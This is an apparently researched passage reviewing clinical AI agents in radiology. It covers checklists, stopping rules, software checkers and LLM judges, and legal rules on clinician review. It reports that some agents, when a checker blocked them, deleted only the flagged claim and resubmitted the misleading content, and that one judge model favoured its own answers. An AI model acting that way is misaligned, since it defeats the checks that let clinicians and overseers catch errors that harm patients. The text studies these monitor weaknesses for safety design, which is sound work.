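Every checklist omits something, and an agent that can look beyond the list may still find it. RadAgent's lung item doesn't name emphysema, for example, but the agent reported emphysema in the published run because CT-Chat's draft had mentioned it. But an agent that is allowed to look elsewhere may not do so. When RadAgent had no reward for adherence, it neglected even the topics it had been told to cover. An agent may also have the same gaps as its checklist, because one language model drafted the list, another decides where else to look, and the two may have learned from similar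 texts.

The right procedure also depends on the patient. A radiologist looks hard at the ribs and spine of a patient who has been in a car accident, but spends more time on the lungs of a patient with a fever. An agent following a fixed procedure spends the same effort on both patients and may take steps that make no sense for one of them. For example, RadAgent's checklist mentions contrast enhancement for scans without contrast.

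The written procedure can handle much of this variation with conditions. MedAgent-Pro skips steps that need missing data, and Radiologist Copilot examines the features of liver lesions only if a segmentation model (software that outlines structures) has found a lesion. This can fail if the segmentation model overlooks a small tumour, because the system then skips the follow-up questions that might have revealed it. Leaving the decision to the agent only helps if the agent has information about how the patients differ. In its published runs, RadAgent received the scan and a request for a report, but no mention of an accident or a fever.

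A third argument is that training can find a better procedure than people would write. Before training, RadAgent had a higher macro-F1 than CT-Chat, but CT-Chat had a significantly higher micro-F1 on the scans from Duke University. After training, RadAgent was significantly better on those scans too. Its tools and checklist did not change, so the improvement came from learning how to use them.

"Better" here means a higher score on 18 abnormalities, and that score gives no credit for finding a broken rib. The training reward gave some credit for finding one, but the published results don't show whether the agent got better at finding fractures. The trained agent settled mostly on a routine that a programmer could have written by hand, consisting of a draft, the classifier and repeated questions to CT-Chat. Roschewitz and colleagues didn't test a hand-written version with the same tools, so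 nobody knows how much the learned choices add. They also warn that the learned routine may work less well if the tools change, in which case the agent would need retraining.

They suggest that developers could later turn the learned routine into a fixed workflow. This would save computing power, because the hospital could switch off tools the agent rarely uses. It might also suit regulators, who may want a system's behaviour to stay stable while researchers test it in a prospective study, one that follows new patients from the start. (What a developer may change after approval is a legal matter.)

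To make RadAgent's behaviour stable, the developer would have to write down the sequence of calls. A radiologist could then review that sequence, including the wording of the questions, which the original checklist review did not cover. Freezing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would not be enough because RadAgent ran at a temperature of 1.0. At that setting, the model picks its words partly at random, so the same scan can lead to different questions on different days.

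### One checklist item written two ways

RadAgent's lung item tells the agent to check for nodules and masses. It gives no size limit and doesn't say what to recommend. A hospital that wanted more control could take both from the guideline that the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists, published in 2017 for nodules that turn up by chance on a CT scan. One item might then read:

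*If the scan shows a single solid nodule with an average diameter of 6 to 8 mm, recommend a repeat CT in 6 to 12 months.*

This matches the guideline's first step for such a nodule, but as an instruction for every chest CT it is unsafe. The guideline does not apply to four groups:

- People younger than 35, in whom lung cancer is very rare and a nodule is more likely to come from an infection.
- Patients with a known cancer, because the nodule may be a metastasis (a tumour that has spread from elsewhere).
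- Patients with a weakened immune system, who may have an infection that needs treatment now.
- People having a scan as part of lung cancer screening, which has its own rules for nodules.

This item could make a patient with bowel cancer and a new 7 mm nodule wait up to a year, when the oncologist might want to act much sooner. As with any omission, the reviewer has to notice without a prompt that the exclusions are missing.

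The two versions give the reviewer different things to check:

| Question for the reviewer | "Check for nodules" | Size limit and interval |
|---|---|---|
| Does the list cover nodules? | Yes | Yes, but only single solid ones of 6 to 8 mm |
| Are the numbers right? | There are none | Compare them with the guideline |
| Are the excluded patients safe? | Check each report | Compare the exclusions with the guideline |
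| Can the agent do it? | Try it on past scans | Check its tools and patient data, then try it on past scans |

The short version can't contain a wrong number, but the agent may still recommend a wrong follow-up interval from its training. The first person able to correct it is the radiologist who reads that patient's report. The detailed version sets the interval in a document that two people can check without time pressure.

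It also shows problems with the agent that can't be seen in the short version. None of RadAgent's ten tools measures a nodule. Its segmentation tools outline only organs and fluid, so it would have to use a vision-language model to estimate the diameter. The guideline uses the average of the longest and shortest diameters, rounded to the nearest millimetre. A nodule of 7 by 3 mm therefore counts as 5 mm and falls below the limit, but a tool that gave only the longest diameter would put it above. RadAgent also received no patient history in the published runs, so it could not have applied any exclusion, except perhaps by inferring it from the scan.

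Leaving out the size is also a problem, because a doctor who reads only "millimetric" can't tell which follow-up advice applies. RadAgent's report in the example run mentions "millimetric nonspecific nodules" in the lungs, a common phrase in the reports it learned from. Elsewhere, Roschewitz and colleagues print a report in which a very similar phrase covers nodules of 7.1 mm and 3 mm. If those nodules were solid and the patient was not in an excluded group, the Fleischner guideline would recommend a repeat scan in three to six months. For two 3 mm nodules in a low-risk patient, it recommends no routine follow-up. The single-nodule item above would cover neither patient.

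The most useful item for this agent is probably between the two. It would require the agent to report the number, size, type and position of the nodules, or write "not measured", and would leave the recommendation to the radiologist, who can look up the patient's history. A hospital could add the follow-up rule once the agent had a reliable measuring tool and access to the patient's record.

### Fixing the checks and leaving the order free

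The same compromise can apply to the whole procedure. People would fix which checks the agent must complete, what it must never do and when it must stop, and the agent would choose the order and the tools. For a chest CT, the rules might look like this:

- **Required checks:** record every checklist topic as normal, abnormal or not assessed.
- **Forbidden actions:** never state a size without a measurement, never drop a finding from the draft without recording why, and never send a report without a radiologist's approval.
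- **Stopping rules:** finish only when every topic has an entry, or hand over to the radiologist after 20 tool calls with the open topics marked.

A radiologist can review these rules in one sitting, and the agent can still return to the lungs after finding an enlarged lymph node. Ordinary software can enforce some of the rules, for example by blocking the final report while an entry is empty or by withholding the function that sends the report. Other rules depend on the model following them, because software can check that the agent wrote "normal" beside "bones" but not whether it examined the bones.

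Stopping rules need particular care. Radiologist Copilot's limit of ten steps is reasonable for a liver, but RadAgent would need 11 tool calls to produce the draft, run the classifier and ask one question on each of nine topics. A limit of ten would cut off at least one check, and the referring doctor might assume that topic was normal unless the report marked it as not assessed.

MedAgent-Pro has a stopping rule for each step. If the model considers a result unreliable, the system abandons that line of investigation, and only completed signs count towards the final risk score. This keeps bad measurements out, but it can make a failed measurement look like good news. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a glaucoma score gives the cup-to-disc ratio a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, and two other signs values of 0.4 and 0.5 and weights of 0.3 and 0.2. The total is

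0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.67

which is above a threshold of 0.5. If the ratio drops out because the image is blurred and the other weights stay the same, the total is 0.22 and the patient appears to be at low risk. (The weights and values are invented.) A safer rule would withhold the score and ask for a new image.

A stopping rule can also make the agent wait for approval. *Scan-do Attitude* (Kang, Vorberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that changes CT scanner settings at a technologist's request. It writes a plain-language plan and a list of exact changes, then submits both to the user for review. With GPT-4o, 52% of the changes matched the correct answer, and the scanner could read 83% of the resulting files. The published rates fit 12 and 19 of 23 requests, so at least seven files would have loaded without an error even though the change was wrong. An automatic check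 that the file opens therefore cannot replace the technologist's review.

The technologist may not catch the mistake either. In one example with a smaller model, the user wanted the initial overview image taken from the side instead of the front. The agent proposed changing the table direction, the wrong setting, and explained the change in confident technical language. The study does not report how often users catch such proposals. Asking users to approve every step would encourage the inattention that follows long runs of correct drafts.

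Leaving the order free can cause problems. Some steps depend on others. For example, the agent can't calculate a ratio before it has outlined both structures. The order may also affect the agent's judgement. RadAgent might rely less on CT-Chat's draft if it examined the scan with other tools before reading it, but nobody has tested this.

### What developers of working agents do

Most developers whose agents are already in use seem to fix the overall sequence of steps. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent followed a workflow whose tasks people had set beforehand. Only one agent explored without such constraints. It worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and automatic tests checked each change before it took effect.

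The survey covered 86 systems in production or pilot use, and respondents gave a number of steps for 60 of them. Of those 60, 68% ran fewer than 10 steps before a human intervened (at most 10 in the paper's summary), and 47% ran fewer than five. Research prototypes ran considerably more.

In one of the case studies, an agent helps clinicians obtain an insurer's approval for treatment. It always checks the patient's coverage first, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks, but it decides how to complete each task. A language model rates the confidence of each answer, and experts receive the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the others. The team often learns of an error only much later, for instance when a patient's approval is delayed.

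The teams also limited what their agents could do. Some agents could read data but not change it, and others had only the access rights of the person using them. These limits can reduce the damage from an error, but they don't make errors less likely. A read-only radiology agent can't alter a patient's record, but it can still draft a report that leaves out a tumour.

These choices show what developers trust after practical experience of failures, but they are weaker evidence of what is safest. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, the answers are self-reported, and most of the systems are used outside medicine, in fields such as finance and technology. Developers may also prefer short, fixed workflows because they are quicker to build and repair. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

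The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of risk. An agent that changes a drug dose in one step can do more harm than one that looks at a scan in 30 steps and hands a draft to a radiologist.

### Missing evidence on patient safety

None of these studies measured whether a tighter or looser procedure leads to fewer missed cancers, fewer unnecessary scans or faster treatment. RadAgent's reward experiment compared report scores and a judge's ratings. Wang and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy on existing datasets, and Yu and colleagues measured how closely drafts resembled past reports. Fan and colleagues reviewed medical agents up to July 2026 and found that researchers examined safety, error recovery and clinician oversight less consistently than task accuracy. They call for prospective studies in real clinical workflows.

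A useful first study could compare three versions of one agent, using the same tools and scans, without measuring patient outcomes. One version would follow a fixed sequence, one would complete required checks in any order, and one would have only a short checklist. Radiologists would correct and sign the drafts, and independent experts would count the important errors left in the signed reports, listing omissions and false content separately. Some scans should show conditions that the checklist doesn't name, since more freedom ought to help the agent there. The study should also include scans of patients to whom the checklist's rules don't apply, to test whether tight rules do harm, as they ought to in these cases.

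Such a study would have to be large. If 2% of signed reports contained an important error with one version and 1% with another, researchers would need about 2,300 reports for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The scans for RadAgent's main test are already public, but radiologists would have to read and sign nearly 7,000 reports to compare three versions, and that reading would be most of the work.

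## Software checks on the draft and on the reviewer

Ordinary software can block a report while a checklist entry is empty, but it can't check whether the entry is right. A second language model can attempt that by checking whether the sources support the draft. Either check can run on the draft before the clinician reads it or on the version the clinician has approved, in which case it also checks the clinician's review.

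### Fixed rules and a second model

A fixed rule compares data, such as two dates or two patient numbers, and gives the same result every time, but it needs the data in separate fields. A second model can interpret ordinary sentences, but its result may change between runs.

| Error in the draft | Fixed rule | Second language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a report that the hospital has since corrected | Catches it from the version number | Can catch it |
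| Claims that somebody phoned the referring doctor, with no record of a call | Catches it from the log | Can catch it |
| Turns "possible embolism" into "embolism" | Usually misses it | Can catch it |
| Copies the wrong side from an outside letter and cites the letter | Usually misses it | Can catch it if another document gives the right side |
| Leaves out a nodule that no document mentions | Misses it | Misses it unless the model can read the scan |

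### Six agents and three levels of checking

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of check on agents that write to patient records. The agents' three tasks were to record a finding and who knew about it, prepare the radiology section for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment), and update the status of a recommended follow-up. The 48 invented cases consisted of German text without images.

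The researchers planted faults in the source documents, not in the agents' drafts. They made second versions of 43 cases, each with a plausible but misleading statement in one outside document. One transfer letter had a collapsed lung on the wrong side, and another letter included a patient's claim that an MRI had been normal, with no report to support it.

Two of the six agents ran on commercial models (GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5) and four on models that anyone can download (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3). Each agent worked through all 91 versions three times. The first time, the software checked only basics such as access rights. The second time, it added 11 fixed rules, and the third time, it also had a separate copy of Gemma-4-31B check each action that passed the rules. The checks ran just before an agent saved or sent anything. If the software blocked an action,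 the agent received the reason and could revise the action twice.

Another program then compared every saved statement with a reference that three radiologists had agreed on. An error counted as high-severity if it could immediately affect care, for instance by ruling out an embolism that was present.

| | Basic checks | With rules | With rules and second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a high-severity error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
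| The same, without a misleading statement | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| The same, with a misleading statement | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Blocked actions | – | 196 | 595 |
| Blocks that stopped a real error | – | 36% | 32% |

Together the checks cut the share of runs with a serious error by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5), or about a third. The second model accounted for 3.5 points of this (0.7 to 6.3) and the rules for 2.8, though the interval for the rules includes zero. These are exploratory averages over six agents, and the change was not clearly different from zero for any single agent.

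The reduction of a third is the study's closest figure to a catch rate, but it is not a detection rate, because some errors remained after the software caught them. A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block. Some agents deleted only the claim that the software had flagged and resubmitted the misleading content.

About two in three blocks were false alarms. With both checks running, there were 404 false alarms in 546 runs, or about three for every four runs. Half of the rules' false alarms came from a single rule that rejected any status claim that had no defined check. Agents completed about as many tasks correctly as before because they could revise and try again, but a clinician who had to settle each false alarm would lose time. In the collapsed lung case, the software wrongly blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times. The agent asked for clarification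 and never saved a summary.

In one published run, a rule worked well. A CT scan had revealed an unexpected pulmonary embolism, and nobody had recorded telling the referring doctor. An X-ray report from the day before noted that the doctor had been told by telephone about fluid around the lung. The agent copied the fluid and the telephone call into its summary of the CT, which could have suggested that the doctor already had the CT result. A rule blocked this because the cited report belonged to a different examination. The agent removed the statement and asked for somebody to tell the doctor about the embolism.

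Rules are less useful when the source itself is wrong. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant runs, whether or not they went on to make a serious error, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in those runs cited it. A wrong statement that cites the document satisfies a rule requiring a citation, and a clinician who follows the link will find that the source supports it.

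Eminovic and colleagues also tried a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the checker for two of the agents. It blocked about half as many actions, and errors did not fall further (+2.1 points, with an interval from −4.3 to 8.4). The researchers infer that the remaining errors look too well supported for a better checker to find. They may be right, but the interval also includes a further fall of four points, more than the original checker's average reduction.

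The choice of agent mattered more than the checks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of runs with only the basic checks, while the other five agents made one in 11.5% to 17.7% of runs with every check. A related Claude model had helped to draft the cases, which may have given Sonnet 5.5 an advantage.

### A trained proofreader

The agents in that experiment wrote the text that the software checked. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) built a checker for reports that radiologists had already written. They trained Meta's Llama-3-70B on chest X-ray reports into which GPT-4 had inserted four types of error. A negation error reverses whether a finding is reported as present, and a left/right error names the wrong side. An interval change error alters a measurement or a comparison with an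 earlier scan, and a transcription error is a misspelt or misheard word.

The team then ran the trained model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports from a New York hospital. They kept only the flags where both models agreed on the type of error, which left 606 reports. Two radiologists reviewed 50 flags for each type of error.

| Type of error | Correct flags in the test on inserted errors (trained model alone) | Real flags that both radiologists confirmed | Real flags that at least one confirmed |
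|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 87% | 24% | 62% |
| Interval change | 91% | 30% | 92% |
| Left/right | 83% | 60% | 76% |
| Transcription | 91% | 84% | 96% |

One reason for the fall is that errors are much rarer in real reports than in the test reports, half of which contained an error. The published scores for negation errors are consistent with the model flagging 55 of 80 reports that had one and 8 of 374 that did not, a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. At those rates, if 20 of 10,000 real reports contained a negation error, the model would find about 14 of them and raise about 214 false alarms, so only 6% of its flags would be right. Requiring a second model to agree removes some false alarms, but it also discards correct flags raised by only one model.

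The training data may also have contributed. Two radiology doctors checked a sample of the invented reports and agreed that GPT-4 had inserted the intended negation error in only 30 of 48. Most of the others merely left a finding out of the impression. A model trained on such examples could learn to flag harmless omissions as contradictions, and a test with the same faulty labels would count those flags as correct.

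The radiologists also disagreed with each other. For interval changes, exactly one of them confirmed the flag in 31 of 50 cases, so the 30% partly reflects different views of what counts as an error. Transcription errors are easier to agree on because a wrong word is visible on the page.

The study gives no detection rate for real reports because nobody read the 54,733 reports that the models had not jointly flagged. The proofreader also works without the images. In one confirmed case, the findings described a heart of normal size and the impression described an enlarged one. Software can point out the contradiction, but a radiologist has to look at the X-ray to decide which statement is wrong. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* quotes Yifan Peng, one of the researchers, describing how the model can highlight passages for a second look.

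### Good scores from a constant answer

A checker that answers "error" every time finds every error. If half of the test notes contain one, its sensitivity is 100% and its precision 50%, which gives

F1 = 2 × (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

A checker that always reports "no error" would score even higher on plain accuracy in a hospital where 2% of notes contain an error, because it would be right 98% of the time.

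Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested models on pairs of clinical notes that were identical except that one contained a wrong sentence. Each model assessed the two notes separately and succeeded on a pair only if it flagged the note with the error and passed the correct one. Tossing a coin for each note would succeed on 25% of pairs. Of 15 models tested in English, Chinese and Japanese, 13 did worse than that on average, and the best reached 28.0%.

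Models can do worse than chance because the two notes in a pair are so similar that a model tends to give both the same answer. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of the wrong notes but passed only 7% of the correct ones, and it got both right in fewer than 5% of pairs. It still had one of the three highest F1 scores on the largest English test. Flagging rates also varied by language. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones.

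When models in that English test flagged both the faulty note and its corrected version, they had quoted the faulty sentence from the first note in about 70% of cases. A reviewer who sees the right sentence highlighted may therefore think the checker can tell faulty text from correct text, even though it would have flagged the corrected version too.

The 15 models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. GPT-5 mini, a commercial model from 2025, succeeded on 42.3% of the English pairs, and newer models may do better. All the errors were replaced sentences, so the test didn't measure how well any model detects omissions. A hospital can run the same test on its own checker by giving it each seeded draft and, separately, the correct original.

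### Judges with the right answer in front of them

Developers also use language models as judges to score other models' answers. *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges perform when they are given the correct diagnosis. Two models answered 40 rare cases, each in five versions with different amounts of information, and two physicians and two senior interns scored the answers from 0 to 1. The researchers then gave four judges 142 failures, defined as answers that scored 0.25 or less, along with the full case, the scoring guide and the correct diagnosis.

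| Judge | Known failures with a valid score | Failures it passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 142 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 100% |

HuatuoGPT-o1, the only judge trained specifically for medicine, passed every failed answer it scored. It had also written some of the answers and tended to favour its own. In one case, a model's reasoning included signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along. Automated judges gave this answer full marks, although the clinicians gave it none. When the correct answer is a short diagnosis, a rule that compares the model's final answer with it might be safer than a judge that also reads a persuasive explanation.

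These figures cover only failures, which is the weakness Zhang and Beheshti describe. A judge that rejected everything would have had a perfect score, so GPT-4o-mini may have been stricter than the others without being more discerning. All four judges are also small or old by current standards, so the experiment does not show how a current model would perform. It does give a reason to test a judge on known failures before relying on it.

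### When the checker misses what the clinician misses

Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors, and a clinician and a software checker each catch 60. The total number caught depends on how many errors both miss.

| | Both catch | Only the clinician | Only the checker | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Same misses | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

As with two human reviewers, together they catch 84 errors if their misses are independent but only 60 if they miss the same ones. A hospital that knows only the two rates can't tell which is the case.

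A checker can do harm if the clinician reads less carefully because of it. Suppose the checker catches 30% of errors, and the share the clinician catches falls from 60% to 40%. Even if their misses are independent, the two together catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58% of errors, slightly less than the 60% the clinician caught alone.

A checker is especially likely to share a drafting model's errors if the two are related. They may have learned the same wrong size limit from the same texts, or use the same image-reading component, as RadAgent's classifier and report generator nearly do. Eminovic and colleagues therefore chose a checker, Gemma-4-31B, from a different model family than the agent they used in development. Gemma later also served as one of the six agents, so it checked its own work. Replacing the checker with Claude changed the Gemma agent's serious errors by −2.1 points (interval −10.0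 to 5.9), which is too uncertain to show whether the shared model mattered.

Systems developed separately don't necessarily fail independently either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program were each given a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and a faint nodule is hard for both a radiologist and a model. But the paper also cites a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which clinicians seemed to differ more from models than models did from one another.

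Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure how often its clinicians and the model are wrong on the same cases before it adopts a tool. Clinicians record their diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, the model answers the same cases, and experts mark both. Each case then goes into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. The share of cases that both get wrong is the double-fault rate.

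In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% overall and the model in 7.5%. Independent errors would coincide in

0.095 × 0.075 = 0.0071

or 0.71% of cases. The observed 1.5% is 2.1 times as high, so the model is a weaker safeguard than its accuracy suggests.

The paper suggests rejecting a tool if the ratio exceeds, for example, 1.2. This is hard to apply. If the whole confidence interval must stay below the limit, a pair with independent errors and these error rates would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts mark 20,000 cases. A smaller audit can still reveal a large overlap, and it shows which kinds of case both get wrong.

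The proposal concerns diagnosis and has not yet produced data from a hospital. It would transfer easily to the review of drafts, because errors deliberately planted in the drafts would provide the reference. The clinician and the checker would review the same altered drafts separately, and the hospital would count the errors that both missed. If either saw the other's judgments, their reviews might no longer be independent. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, for example, the AI repeated diagnoses it had already seen. For the same reason, Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to judge first or in parallel, and an independent second clinician to settle disagreements. They also recommend repeating the count after every major update, since a new version can be more accurate on average but fail more often where clinicians fail.

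### What software can add to the review of a checklist

None of these experiments tested a checker on a reusable checklist, but several of the methods can be applied to one. Rules can find the simplest faults in RadAgent's list, such as the repeated mention of the breastbone, and flag any item that mentions contrast when the scans were done without it. If each item cites a guideline, a rule can confirm that the cited guideline exists and is the current edition.

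Comparing an item's content with its source takes more care. In the earlier example of the mistaken 8 mm nodule limit, a rule that searches the cited passage for that number may find it in a sentence about a different step and approve the item. A second model can look for the sentence that answers the exact question and display it beside the item, so the radiologist can compare the two numbers without searching for them.

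The software should also run the comparison in the other direction, checking that every recommendation and every excluded group in the guideline has a matching item in the checklist. For the rule about a single nodule, it could report that the checklist fails to exclude patients with a known cancer or a weakened immune system. This addresses the reviewer's main difficulty with omissions, but only for points in the guideline. RadAgent's checklist doesn't name a guideline, so someone would first have to choose one.

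False alarms matter much less for a checklist than for case-level drafts. If software flags nine problems in a checklist and six are false alarms, a radiologist can dismiss those six in a few minutes. But at the rate in the agent experiment, checking 10,000 drafted records would produce about 7,400 false alarms.

The radiologist still has to choose the guideline and decide whether it suits the hospital's patients. If two guidelines differ, software can show both limits, but the choice depends on how many missed cancers the hospital would accept to avoid unnecessary scans. An item that no guideline mentions may still be worth keeping if the department has missed that finding before. Even if the software flags nothing, the radiologist needs to read the list, preferably after writing their own, because a checker trained on the same texts as the drafting model may have missed the same organ.

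## What the law expects a clinician's review to do

When a clinician approves a draft, the hospital gets another reading of the text and a person who is responsible for it. Software can also find errors in a draft, but it has no professional licence that can be revoked. A reviewer can take responsibility without finding the errors, as when a doctor reads a reply, overlooks a wrong dose and sends it. Finding an error also doesn't require the authority to take responsibility, since a layperson could notice that a report mixes up left and right.

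Lawmakers regulate a medical AI tool less strictly when a clinician will check its output. This assumes that the clinician can find the tool's errors, and the clinician remains accountable for any that get through. None of the rules below sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

An invented case shows how they differ. A hospital adopts a chest CT checklist that a model drafted and one radiologist corrected. The draft had no item for the bones, and the radiologist didn't notice. (RadAgent's real checklist includes them.) Months later, a patient's report omits a tumour in the spine. The hospital's radiologists may have used the checklist as an on-screen reminder, or an agent may have followed it to draft a report that another radiologist signed.

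### Software whose reasons a clinician can check

In the United States, the FDA oversees software that counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal such as a heart tracing.
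2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing the intended patients, the data the software needs, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its output. The FDA links this exclusion to automation bias, which it expects to be worse under time pressure.

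But the condition concerns what the developer intends. A developer can supply everything a careful reader would need without showing that clinicians read it, although the FDA notes that some products may need usability testing. Color Health's cancer software cited the sentences behind its answers, but the physician checking them spent only about four seconds on each.

Software that analyses images fails the first condition, even if a clinician can easily check its output. A radiologist can compare a drafted sentence with the scan, which may be easier than checking a risk score against the studies behind it. But Congress based the condition on the type of data, and the FDA notes that it has regulated image-analysis products as devices for many years.

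The FDA's treatment of radiology drafting software depends on whether the radiologist or the software makes the findings. If the software summarises a radiologist's findings and adds a recommendation based on guidelines, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements, provided that a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text. If the same software also produces the findings from the image, the agency treats it as a device.

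The agent in the invented case works from CT scans, so it is a device. The on-screen reminder might be exempt, since the FDA's examples of exempt software include evidence-based order sets. However, under the guidance, reference information other than published studies and guidelines should be independently verified and omit nothing material. A list that leaves out the bones does not meet that standard, and if it cites no guideline, its readers have little basis for reviewing it.

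The guidance is not binding. It also decides only which products the FDA oversees, not who compensates the patient with the spinal tumour.

### Changing the checklist after authorisation

When the hospital discovers the omission, it will want to add a line about bones to the checklist immediately. If the checklist is part of an authorised device, the added line changes how the device handles every later scan, so the manufacturer has to consider whether it needs new authorisation.

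A manufacturer can describe future changes to a product in a predetermined change control plan, which it includes in its original application and the FDA authorises together with the product. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, though other modifications may still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan includes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

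For a chest CT agent, a plan might allow the manufacturer to add a body region to the checklist. It could require a test on scans with known abnormalities in that region and limit how much the agent's results elsewhere may worsen. The line about bones could then go into use as soon as the agent met both conditions. A plan that covered only retraining the agent's classifier would not allow this addition.

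This kind of validation can find problems that a clinician misses when reading. RadAgent's checklist question about medical devices looked reasonable, but one of the agent's tools failed to answer it. A plan would make the manufacturer responsible for testing such a question, rather than the radiologist who corrected the wording.

The drawback is that changes the plan doesn't cover take longer. Suppose the hospital performs 10,000 chest CTs a year and the missing item matters in 5% of them. If a new application takes six months, about 250 more patients are affected before the correction arrives. In the meantime, the hospital can tell the radiologists who sign the reports to check the bones themselves.

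RadAgent's developers say users can adapt its checklist. In an authorised product, those changes would probably have to be more limited, because a hospital that rewrote the checklist on its own would be using a version that neither the manufacturer nor the FDA had assessed.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 14*), overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The law also names automation bias, and overseers must be able to "remain aware" of it. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the hospital, as the deployer, to carry out.

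Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since 20 hours of training did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from wrong recommendations. The provider can design a clear display, but it can't control some other causes of automation bias, such as how many reports a hospital requires a radiologist to sign each day.

Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, with some exceptions. A hospital can therefore have one person oversee a chest CT agent without breaching that requirement.

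These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, including medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by August 2027. Systems already on the market before the new dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and adding one line to a checklist is unlikely to count. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may matter for public hospitals. An agent that a private hospital buys in 2026 could therefore stay outside Article 14 indefinitely.

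The European Parliament and Council also relaxed the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The Commission can also limit particular requirements for products whose own safety law already gives equivalent protection.

Article 14 concerns oversight of a system in use, so in the invented case it would apply to the agent but not to the earlier drafting and correcting of the list. The overseer would be the radiologist who reads the agent's reports. Even if those reports never mention bones, a well-designed display could help by listing the regions the agent had not assessed.

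### Reviewed messages without an AI label

California regulates AI-written messages more directly. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), in force since January 2025, a clinic or hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must say in the message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The rule doesn't apply to messages about appointments or bills, or to any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed".

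The law does not define review or specify how long it should take. A doctor appears to meet the condition by reading a draft carefully, even if they miss a dangerous error. Clicking "send" without reading does not meet it, but the record system may show the same approval in both cases. Some doctors in the message experiment sent wrong drafts unedited. If they had read those drafts and the patients had been real, the patients would have received the errors with no sign that AI had written the text.

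An earlier version of the bill, as the California Assembly summarised it, required an AI disclaimer even on messages that a clinician had reviewed, though the disclaimer could mention the review. The final exemption is simpler and spares patients a warning on a reply that their doctor may have largely rewritten. But it also gives patients one less reason to question a reply that the doctor only skimmed.

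The exemption applies to each message, so approving reusable instructions once is not enough. If the agent's report goes to the patient, the hospital can leave out the label only if a licensed provider has read that report. The checklist is not a message to a patient, and AB 3030 does not specify who may correct it.

A newer California law, AB 1979, puts a duty on the institution. Providers of health care must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement when software informs a patient's care. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The bill's July version, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), also barred hospitals and practices from using AI alone to perform any clinical function that requires a licence.

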